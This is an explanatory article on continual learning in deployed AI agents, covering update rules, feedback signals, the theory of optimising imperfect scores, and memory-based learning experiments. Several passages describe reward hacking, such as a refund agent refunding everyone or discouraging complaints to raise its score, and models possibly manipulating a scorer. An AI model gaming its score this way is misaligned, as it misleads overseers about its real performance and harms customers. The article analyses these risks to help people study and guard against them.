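# Continual learning in deployed AI agents and the scores that guide it

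## What it means for a deployed agent to keep learning

An AI agent is a language model and its surrounding software, which together act over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a code interpreter or a shop's order database. Continual learning means using experience to change the agent so that it does better at later work and keeps its earlier abilities. Most agents do not learn in this sense. A developer trains the model, freezes it, tests it and releases it, and the system then stays the same from one customer to the next.

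A change could go in the model's weights, which are the numbers inside it that training sets, or in the harness, which is the software around the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, the harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools and repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete. Many harnesses also keep something from one task to the next, such as notes, rules, revised instructions or small reusable procedures known as skills. Everything a harness keeps this way is the agent's persistent state. An agent is frozen if it keeps nothing from one task to the next, in either its weights or its persistent state.

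Changing the persistent state doesn't require a training run. Wang (2026) points out in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that an agent can get better at its job while the model stays the same, for instance by learning to pick the right tool or to check that a task is finished.

### One refund on two days

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. On Monday, a customer asks to return headphones they bought with a gift card. The shop's policy is to refund such purchases to the gift card, but the agent sends the money to the customer's bank card, and a supervisor later marks the case as failed. On Tuesday, another customer makes the same request.

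If the agent is frozen, Monday's failure has no effect on Tuesday. The weights and instructions are the same and the notebook is still empty, so the same request produces the same probabilities over possible answers. Language models answer with some randomness, so the agent may get Tuesday's case right by luck, but its odds are no better than before. If the agent learns, something from Monday carries over to the second case. The agent may have written a note after the failure, which the harness now adds to the model's input, or the developer may have used Monday's transcript to adjust the weights.

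The quality of the note depends on what the agent found out. *Learning on the Job* (2026) made a very similar comparison between three versions of an agent that works from written policy. The first version could search the complete policy but kept nothing between trials. The second learned only whether it had succeeded after each task, and wrote its own lesson from the conversation and that result. The third also received the verified sequence of correct actions whenever it failed. After a failure, the software allowed the second version to record what went wrong, but not to assert a correct action it could not verify. In the refund case, the second agent's note would be "do not send gift-card refunds to a bank card", and the third agent's would name the right destination and the steps for sending the refund there.

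Notes can also make an agent worse at tasks it used to handle correctly. An agent that writes "never refund to a bank card" after a gift-card case will get that case right but mishandle ordinary refunds. This is why the definition of continual learning also requires an agent to keep its earlier abilities.

### The update rule

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a paper that introduces a benchmark of professional tasks, puts all of these cases into one line:

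(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

- θₙ (theta) is the model's weights before update number n.
- sₙ is the persistent state before that update: the notes, skills and other retained information outside the weights.
- eₙ is the experience available for the update. It includes the record of what the agent did and what its tools returned, along with any reward, verdict or correction. It can pool many tasks and reach back to old ones.
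- Uₙ is the procedure that turns the old weights and state into new ones. It might be a training run, or a prompt that asks the model to write down a lesson.

The index n counts updates, so a single task can contain several of them, or none. In the refund example with a note, θ stays the same, s goes from an empty notebook to one with a line in it, and e is Monday's transcript plus the supervisor's verdict. The rule then simplifies to Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). For a frozen agent, both θ and s stay the same.

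U also has an index because the update procedure can itself change. For example, if the persistent state includes instructions for writing lessons and the agent revises them, its next update will work differently. *Continual Learning Exam* uses the term recursive self-improvement only for retained changes like this, which alter how later improvements are made. An agent that adds notes about refunds under a fixed procedure is learning only about refunds.

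An update that makes the agent worse still satisfies the equation. This worry is older than language models. In 1989, researchers found that when a neural network learned tasks one after another, new training could overwrite what the shared weights had stored earlier, an effect now known as catastrophic forgetting. Much of the later work on continual learning has been on ways to limit this effect, such as replaying old examples during new training.

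Language models gave agents a way to learn without changing their weights. By 2020 researchers had shown that a large model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and from 2023 agents began to store lessons and skills and add them to later prompts. These notes cannot overwrite the weights, but a bad one can still mislead the model that reads it. The method is also not yet reliable. The best of the 17 systems tested in the exam, all with fixed weights, passed fewer than half of its levels.

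### Four levels

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort systems by where the adaptation lives and how long it lasts.

- A frozen system treats every query as independent of the others.
- In-context learning (which they label CL1) lets information build up over the turns of one session, inside the text the model is currently reading. It vanishes when the session ends.
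- Storage-based learning (CL2) adds an external store that the system can write to and read from in later sessions. Their examples include the memory feature in ChatGPT, agent skills and agents that edit their own files.
- Parameter-based learning (CL3) changes the system itself after release, usually its weights, in response to what it has met.

Their use of "frozen" is stricter than the one above. An agent that reads an error message, tries again and forgets the episode when the task ends counts as CL1 on their scale, but it is still frozen in the sense above because it keeps nothing from one task to the next.

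The levels can be combined, and the upper two can run separately for each user or centrally for everyone. These choices affect how far a bad lesson spreads. A misunderstanding within a session ends when the session does. A wrong note persists until someone deletes it, but people can open the file and read it. A wrong adjustment to weights that all customers share affects all of them, and people can't read what the model learned as they could read a note.

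According to Pacchiardi and colleagues, in-context learning and memory features are already in wide use, while weight changes after release are still being actively researched. They also note that current pre-release tests assume the system will stay the same. At least one product, Cursor's coding model Composer, already comes close to the top level, CL3. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that turns users' reactions into a training signal, updates the weights, runs a set of tests and ships the result, as often as every five hours. Whether this counts as CL3 is arguable, since Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude new versions that a provider releases, and each cycle of Cursor's loop ends in a release. The distinction hardly matters to users, because the model they use in the afternoon may have learned from that morning's work.

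Larger vendors are building similar loops for their customers' agents. InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026) describes a service that links records of live use, expert annotations and evaluations to an optimiser. The optimiser, which was still in preview in November, generates and ranks possible changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model.

### Signals from outside

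All of this depends on what goes into e. A transcript alone shows what the agent did, but not whether it was right. To learn that, the agent needs a signal from outside, and the common signals differ a good deal in the resources they require and the information they contain.

| Signal | In the refund case | How much it tells the agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result or error message | The payment system rejects the transfer and names the reason | Often the exact fault, but only for faults the software checks | Little more than computing time |
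| Outcome verdict | A supervisor marks the case as failed | One bit | Someone, or some program, must be able to recognise the right outcome |
| Correction | The supervisor writes out the right steps | The answer itself | Expert time for every failure |
| User reaction | The customer complains, or does not write again | Little in a single case, and that ambiguous | Almost nothing per case, but it takes a great many cases |
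| Judge grade | A second language model reads the transcript and gives it 6 out of 10, with reasons | As much as the reasons contain, if they are right | A call to a model |

Automatic checks can score parts of an agent's work, but they may not show whether the agent completed its task. *C-World* (2026), a system that creates practice environments for agents, computes part of its reward directly from the logs, checking, for instance, whether each tool call had the correct format and whether the steps came in a permissible order. These signals are easy to compute, reproducible and independent of any judge's opinion. To decide whether the agent completed the task, however, C-World takes a majority vote of three language models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes signals from watching the environment as frequent and free of labelling costs, but warns that they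 may not directly reflect success at the task. For example, a payment system can accept a refund that the shop's policy forbids.

Corrections close that gap, but they take labour. According to the survey, they also require a reliable way to decide which cases to send to a person. An agent that is confidently wrong about gift cards, for example, will not ask for help.

Users, on the other hand, are already there. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, calls the user the ideal verifier, because the person who set the task cares whether it got done. But users seldom give a score, so their opinion has to be inferred from what they do next. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting signal is so noisy that it takes large batches to see any progress. Each of Cursor's cycles starts from billions of tokens (word fragments) of user interaction.

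Judges provide scores where no test exists and no user has replied. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, says they can assess open-ended quality, which automatic checks handle badly. It also lists their faults, including position bias, where the order of two answers affects which one a judge prefers.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much different feedback signals help. Eight models from 2025 attempted the same problems for up to 20 rounds, with different feedback between attempts. On two coding benchmarks, average accuracy was 66.4% when the models saw only their own earlier attempts, 73.4% when they also judged those attempts, and 75.0% when they saw the results of public tests. Self-judgement therefore worked nearly as well as public tests, and it cost less in model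 calls ($70.7 against $81.6). On mathematics and knowledge questions, the gap between self-judgement and external feedback was wider. Accuracy was 62.5% without feedback, 67.1% with self-judgement, and 75.1% when the models were told after each attempt whether their answer was correct. Tu and colleagues treat the 75.1% as an upper bound, since in real settings the correct answer is often unavailable or too expensive to obtain.

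These are retries at one problem, so they measure how much information a signal carries but don't show whether a later customer benefits from it. Critiques from a judge don't always help, either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* cites the JETTS tests, in which revising answers based on a judge's critique was ineffective.

### True success and the score

R stands for true success: how far the agent's work achieved what the people behind it wanted. R̂ (read "R-hat") is the proxy score, the measured signal that the learning process is meant to raise. Any of the signals in the table, alone or combined, can serve as R̂. Nobody can measure R directly, so it never appears in eₙ. Researchers estimate it with a second measure that the learning process does not use.

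R̂ and R can diverge because R̂ records only some of what R covers, while the update procedure responds only to R̂. Suppose the shop scores its agent by the share of customers who do not write back within a day. Correct refunds raise that score, but so does refunding everyone who asks, entitled or not, and so does sending a reply so discouraging that the customer gives up. All three earn the same credit, so the agent will drift towards whichever it finds most easily. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a programming model scored on code complexity can learn to split its code into artificially small functions. Raising R̂ in ways that do not serve R, or that harm it, is called reward hacking. Training a separate model to predict what users want does not remove the problem. Users' intentions are so varied, and so much of them goes unstated, that *The Verification Horizon* calls such a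 model a "static, lossy proxy".

### The ambition

An agent that keeps learning is much harder to test than a frozen one. The best-known case for accepting that difficulty is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, by Silver and Sutton (2025), two researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error from rewards. They argue that imitation of human text is nearing its limits. Developers have used up most of the high-quality data or soon will, and no amount of it contains discoveries that people have not yet made. An agent's own experience has neither limit, because it grows richer as the agent gets stronger. Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by people, generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the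 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton want deployed agents to keep learning over months or years, not just within single conversations. A health assistant would follow a user's sleep and activity over many months and adjust its advice to the trend. Its reward would come from what happened to the user, such as a change in resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton contrast this with "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates the advice before anyone has seen its effects. They argue that an agent trained on such ratings cannot discover a strategy that the rater fails to appreciate. People can still supply the reward if they report consequences, for example by rating a cake after eating it instead of judging its recipe. By this standard, a customer's complaint is a grounded signal, unlike a judge's grade on the transcript.

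Both have since left their employers to pursue the idea. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Silver had left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and in April Sovereign AI (2026), a British government body, announced that it was backing the company. Sutton has launched Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed. The two founders may no longer agree on whether existing methods are a good enough foundation. The 2025 essay argued that existing technology was strong enough, given the right algorithms. In The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas.

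AlphaProof is also a favourable case. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, so R̂ is about as close to R as it ever gets. Heart rates and sales figures are much further from R, and Silver and Sutton accept that a single measured quantity is not enough to guide a general-purpose assistant. They propose an adjustable reward, in which a neural network selects and combines signals from the environment to suit the user's goal, and the network is adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction. A mistaken reward could then "often be incrementally corrected", much as people change a target once they see others gaming it. They concede that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents which act alone for long periods leave people fewer chances to intervene. The correction also relies on someone being dissatisfied, so it would not be triggered by a customer who is happy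 to have received a refund against the shop's policy.

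## Theory: what happens when an imperfect score is optimised

The shop's complaint score does not distinguish a correct refund from an undeserved one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to this kind of lost detail. According to its Proxy Compression Hypothesis, scoring reduces many features of good work, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, to one number or a pass mark, so very different behaviours can get the same score. Optimisation then favours whichever of these behaviours gets the score most easily. If developers repair the scorer while the agent keeps training against it, the two adapt to each other, which often makes the scorer's blind spots persist.

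The hypothesis describes a tendency. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that compression does not make hacking inevitable, because a single number is enough if it ranks the possible outcomes correctly. At least in simplified settings, mathematics can show how often a proxy does this and how hard one can safely optimise a proxy that doesn't.

### Proxies that can never mislead

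Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. It compares policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Write J(π) for the average true success of a policy π, and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy score. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

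Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

A proxy score is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the learner's score but makes its work worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it leaves out the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two cleaned.

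The proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Suppose it can also decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning the kitchen every day is worth 1 to the owner and scores 0, while cleaning the attic half the time is worth 0.5 and scores 0.5. Switching from the kitchen to the attic then raises the score but lowers true success, so the proxy becomes hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as true success does, or if one of the two measures gives every policy the same value. For policies with a memory, the proof uses mixtures. If the proxy is unhackable, both measures share a best policy and a worst one, and an agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide which of them to follow. Suppose another policy, π, equals a mixture that follows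 the best policy 80% of the time on true success, but equals a 60% mixture on the proxy. A 70% mixture then scores higher than π on the proxy but lower on true success. An unhackable proxy therefore requires the two percentages to match for every policy, which means that both measures rank all policies in the same order. A separate proof covers policies without memory. Considering only policies that already score close to the maximum doesn't remove the problem.

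If an agent can choose from only a finite number of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. This could in principle apply to an agent that learns through notes of limited length, since a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many such notes. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to tell whether the shop's complaint score is such a proxy.

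The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A single badly ordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if no learner would ever encounter it. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe, controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. An agent that keeps learning after deployment would need such a check after every update.

### How much optimisation a proxy can bear

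The theorem leaves open how much optimisation it takes to do harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, as a stand-in for true success. This "gold" model had 6 billion weights. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

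The experiments optimised the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score, while its weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights to raise the proxy score of the model's answers.

To measure how far either method had moved the model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take an answer from the optimised model and compute the logarithm of how many times likelier it is there than in the original model. The average of this quantity over the optimised model's answers is the KL divergence, and its unit is the nat. With d for its square root, and the original model's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the results:

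- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast true success rises at first, and β how strongly the losses grow with distance.

For best-of-n, one can calculate the distance directly. Each possible answer has a rank u, the share of the original model's answers that score below it. For a single answer from the original model, all values of u from 0 to 1 are equally likely. The best of n answers has a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over best-of-n answers, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

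Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration:

| d | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from (n) | True success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

True success peaks at d = 2. At d = 4 the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the model does worse than before any optimisation. In the experiments the proxy score kept rising past the peak, so the decline can't be detected from that score. With these numbers, the harm also comes late, because each further step in d requires many times more answers.

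Reinforcement learning moved the model much further in KL for the same gains and losses, so Gao and colleagues warned against using KL to compare methods. Their curve for reinforcement learning also can't hold close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked after more optimisation. The size of the language model made little difference to where the peak lay, though Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier and did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance.

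They attribute α and β to different kinds of error. If a proxy were true success plus independent, normally distributed noise, some of the optimisation would select for favourable noise. This would lower α, but true success would keep rising. They think the actual decline, captured by β, comes mostly from answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, a proxy may have learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and continue to reward length after it has stopped helping.

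Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the reward model, which is relevant to agents that learn continually. Suppose developers divide the optimisation into k equal stages and train a fresh reward model at each stage. If α and β stay the same and the distances covered in the stages add up to d, the final gold score under reinforcement learning is higher by β·d·log k than with a single reward model. Fresh feedback would thus offset part of the decline but would not change the loss due to noise. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail once the stages became too short.

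### What later work changed

These curves come from models of the GPT-3 generation, and later papers have corrected or extended them. The distance formula for best-of-n is only an upper limit. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As n grows, best-of-n returns the good answer almost every time, but the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n, so it suits long pieces of text better than a choice between approving and refusing a refund.

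The decline also occurs with some newer methods that use no separate reward model and instead train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true success grows roughly as

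√min(log M, K).

The model treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. The data are informative only about answers that appeared in a comparison, and the best of m such draws lies about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean when m is large. Whatever the data, a budget of K limits the gain to at most √(2K) standard deviations. K should therefore grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information unused, while a larger one risks optimising the proxy's errors.

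Adding feedback is a slow remedy, because in the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested that range with a 70-billion-weight gold model and found that √(log M) explained 97 to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels were noise-free, and about 95% when they were noisy. They collected all the comparisons beforehand from one fixed model. A deployed agent gathers its feedback while it changes, a case they leave to future work.

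### Weights, selection and text

A deployed agent may also learn by editing its notes, which neither best-of-n nor reinforcement learning describes. Wahi treats all three methods in one framework. Each method starts from the same policy π₀ and can reach a set of other policies within its budget, which may be training compute, a number of candidate answers or a length of text. Every reachable policy has a true success J, a proxy score Ĵ, a gap Ĵ − J and a KL divergence from π₀.

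Some methods make that divergence easier to limit than others. Developers can penalise it during weight training, and selection automatically limits it to at most log n − (n − 1)/n. Text changes have no such cap, though people can at least read a new line and undo it. Limiting the length of the text wouldn't reliably limit the divergence, because a one-line instruction can transform an agent's behaviour while a long addition may change almost nothing.

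A limit on KL provides some protection. If the scorer's error always stays within a range of width w, moving away from π₀ can change the gap by at most w·√(KL/2). With w = 1, a KL divergence of 0.02 allows at most 10 percentage points of additional error. But the guarantee weakens quickly. Choosing the best of four answers gives a KL of up to 0.64, which allows up to 56 points.

The method that moves an agent furthest is not necessarily the most dangerous. Wahi shows this with a small example, which we can picture as an agent with three stock replies. None of them helps the customer, but the judge gives full marks to the second. At the start, the agent uses each reply a third of the time.

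- Method A can move to probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%. This is a large move, with a KL of 0.280, but the overrated reply becomes rarer. The largest gap within A's reach is the 0.33 it started with.
- Method B can move to 33%, 40% and 27%. The KL is only 0.013, but the gap grows to 0.40.

The result of optimisation depends on where the scorer's mistakes lie in relation to the behaviour a method can reach. Wahi also calculates a case with five possible outputs and an average true success of 0.31 at the start. When the judge overrates two rare outputs, best-of-n first raises true success to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10, while a restricted family of small adjustments, meant as a rough analogue of prompt editing, ends at 0.60. When the judge instead overrates the most common output, true success for the restricted family drops to 0.04 while its proxy score reaches 0.87. These are exact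 calculations on invented numbers, so they refute a general ranking of the methods but don't show how often either case occurs in practice.

Real agents often combine the methods. For example, a revised prompt can make an exploit more common, selection then favours it, and training on the selected answers builds it into the weights. The best-of-n limit covers only the selection step, and it is measured from the model's outputs under the revised prompt. KL divergences also don't generally add up across steps, so keeping each step within a safe limit doesn't guarantee that the combined change is safe.

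### Choosing the luckiest change

An agent can overestimate its improvement even when its scorer makes no mistakes. Suppose it tries 100 changes to its instructions, none of which affects its true pass rate of 50%. It scores each change on 100 cases and keeps the one with the highest score. A pass rate measured on 100 cases has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. If the results are independent, the highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With the chosen change, the agent therefore appears to pass about 62.5% of cases, a gain of 12.5 points, but it will still pass only about 50% of new cases.

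Trying more changes increases this false gain, though slowly. With 1,000 useless changes, the best-scoring one looks about 16 points better. Adding test cases reduces the false gain faster, since scoring each change on 400 cases halves it.

The inequality that limited real gains in Aouad and colleagues' model also limits this false gain. They trace the inequality to earlier work by Russo and Zou on bias in data analysis. A choice among 100 changes has a KL divergence of at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, so the apparent gain can be at most 5 × √(2 × 4.6), or about 15 points, compared with the actual figure of 12.5.

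Selecting changes by their noisy scores can still be worthwhile if some of the changes really work. Suppose the true effects of the changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise still has a standard deviation of 5 points. The change with the highest score will appear to gain about 13.5 points. According to Gao and colleagues, the real share of such a gain is the variance of the true effects divided by the total variance, which here is 4/(4 + 25), or 14%, so the agent has improved by about 1.9 points. On average, noise of this kind exaggerates progress but doesn't reverse it.

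The usual defence is a holdout, a set of cases kept out of the learning process and used only to check the result. A holdout works as intended the first time. But if its results then determine which change to keep, and the next change builds on that one, the agent is learning from the holdout too.

Combining changes that scored well by luck can mislead even more than choosing the luckiest one. Suppose 100 sets of random yes-or-no rulings cover the same 100 refund claims. If only the sets that got more than half the claims right vote on each claim, the majority will be right on just over 70% of them. Because the rulings are random, the majority would get only half of any new claims right. Blum and Hardt described this attack on the public leaderboards of machine-learning competitions in 2015. Keeping every note that seemed to help could build up the same kind of false progress in an agent's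 notebook.

Their remedy, the Ladder, reports a new best score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, so small lucky gains give the competitor no information. Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in the same year. When the learner asks for a score, it receives the score from its own training cases. If that score differs from the holdout score by more than a threshold, it instead receives the holdout score with random noise added. Both methods allow many more checks than a plain holdout because each check reveals less.

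Information about the test cases can leak without anyone copying them. Wahi notes that even an overall score leaks information if it is repeatedly used to decide what to keep or when to stop, and recommends a final set of cases that nobody has used. New cases also don't correct for a biased judge. If the judge that guided the learning also grades the holdout, the results will reveal memorisation of earlier cases but not the judge's preference for certain phrases.

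### When an imperfect score is good enough

Many errors in a score are harmless. A judge that scores every answer ten points too high still ranks them correctly, so choosing by its score never picks a worse answer over a better one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, regard Skalse and colleagues' standard of perfect ordering as too restrictive to be useful. Designers choose a proxy because it tracks success in ordinary behaviour, so they require only a positive correlation r between the two under the starting policy. They count optimisation as reward hacking only if the optimised policy achieves less true success than the starting one. In their traffic simulator example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times. A learner that maximises average speed makes its self-driving cars block the slip roads, so the motorway flows freely while the cars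 behind them wait indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on the change in true success. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, it is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Like KL, χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved, but it grows much more when the policy does things that used to be rare. If r = 0.8 and the proxy score rises by 0.5 with χ² = 0.25, true success must rise by at least 0.25. If the same rise takes a larger move, with χ² = 1, the lower bound falls to −0.125, so improvement is no longer guaranteed.

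The standard distance compares the probabilities of single actions, but small changes in action can add up over an agent's long task. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin each time ended with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often each policy reaches each situation. They expected the choice of comparison to matter once language-model agents were trained on long conversations and tool use. In all five of their test environments, learners with this kind of penalty beat the starting policy, while learners without any penalty fell below it.

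Whether a KL penalty works can also depend on how often the scorer makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy as true success plus an error. If extreme errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution) and the error is independent of true success, relaxing the penalty lets true success grow without limit. If extreme errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true success.

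A calculation shows why. Suppose a policy wants to add 10 points to its average score through rare answers that the scorer overrates by at least t points. It must give such an answer with probability 10/t. The cost in KL depends on how likely the answer was at the start:

| Size of error (t) | Cost if errors above t have probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Cost if they have probability e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
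|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.15 nats | about 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0003 nats | about 10 nats |

If the score's error has a heavy tail, the penalty for exploiting it shrinks as the error grows, so the penalty hardly restrains the agent. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that their distributions mostly looked light-tailed. A score with a fixed range, such as a pass rate, rules out this failure. Profit has no fixed range, so an agent rewarded with it is not protected, and capping the reward would make the agent ignore huge gains and losses.

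True success can decline even when a score's errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues saw a decline, probably with light-tailed errors, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on the quality of the answers. One of their examples is a judge that scores very good and very bad work exactly, but scores middling work erratically, though correctly on average. The highest scores then go to middling work that the judge happened to overrate, and selecting harder for a high score brings true success back to average.

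### What a developer would need to know

The developers of the shop's agent don't know enough about R to apply these results. They could estimate Laidlaw and colleagues' r by asking experts to grade a sample of ordinary cases, but the sample would contain few of the rare mistakes that optimisation exploits. Wahi warns that a judge can agree well with experts on ordinary work and still make a small class of errors that comes to dominate once an agent adapts to the judge.

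Developers also cannot read the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve off the proxy score. They can fit α and β only after measuring true success at several distances, and the curve may have a different shape altogether. Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues on selection methods, in which true success can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The distance is also hard to measure when a developer rents a model and cannot see the probabilities of its answers.

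Continual learning also breaks assumptions behind most of the proofs, which compare policies in a fixed environment, usually with a fixed starting point and a fixed scorer. In deployment, each accepted update becomes the starting point for the next, customers change what they ask for, and a new tool can make new exploits possible. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

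Sampling noise is the only source of error in a score that developers can estimate in advance, using the number of changes they try and the number of cases they score. For other errors, they need a separate measure of success. A more careful judge may not provide one if the evidence isn't in what it reads. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) reports a pilot in which even a strong judge accepted changes as progress while real outcomes stagnated or fell.

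## Experiments in which memory and instructions learn while the weights stay fixed

Researchers who simulate a workplace decide in advance what the right outcome is, so they can have a separate measure of success. Several groups have used such simulations to test agents that change only their persistent state (s in the update rule) and keep the weights θ fixed.

### The cycle

Most of these agents learn in the same five steps. In the refund example, they would be:

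1. Act. The agent handles Monday's gift-card return and sends the money to the customer's bank card.
2. Receive feedback. The supervisor marks the case as failed.
3. Reflect. The harness gives the model the transcript and the verdict, and asks it what went wrong.
4. Write. The model condenses its conclusion into a short lesson, which the harness saves.
5. Retrieve. On Tuesday, the harness or the agent itself searches the saved lessons, and the relevant one goes into the model's input.

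The cycle goes back to Reflexion (2023), in which an agent wrote a critique of its own attempt and used it when retrying the task.

A correct lesson is useless if the agent doesn't retrieve it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each task. The agent received the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where the memory contained it.

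### Ninety-seven banking tasks

Three researchers at The Memory Company tested the whole cycle in *Learning on the Job*, the paper that the refund example drew on, which compares three agents. Their tasks come from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. A second model plays a customer with a hidden goal, and the agent talks to the customer and changes records in the bank's database. The agent passes if the database ends in the right state, which software can check without a judge in 96 of the 97 tasks.

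The agent doesn't know the bank's rules at the start and has to find them by keyword search in about 700 policy documents. The researchers put the best published results at around 25%, and at only about 40% when the prompt includes the relevant documents. All three versions of the agent could search the documents, so any difference between them comes from the memory. The memory started empty, and each version attempted all 97 tasks once before repeating any, for a total of four trials per task.

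| Model | Feedback the agent learned from | Success rate over all trials | Tasks solved at least once | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large | One-bit verdict | 10.3% | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large | Verdict and corrections | 17.0% | 32 | 0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Verdict and corrections | 39.7% | 62 | 0.83 |

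For Mistral Large, verdicts alone raised success to 1.6 times the baseline, and corrections to 2.6 times. It is less certain that verdicts helped, because the 95% interval for their gain is 0.8 to 7.2 percentage points, compared with 5.7 to 15.7 for corrections. The researchers skipped the verdict-only version for Claude Sonnet 5 because of its cost.

These averages understate what the agents had learned by the end, because they include the first trial. With corrections, Mistral Large solved 9 tasks on the first trial and 23 on the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 5 went from 26 to 48. Without memory, both models' results stayed about the same.

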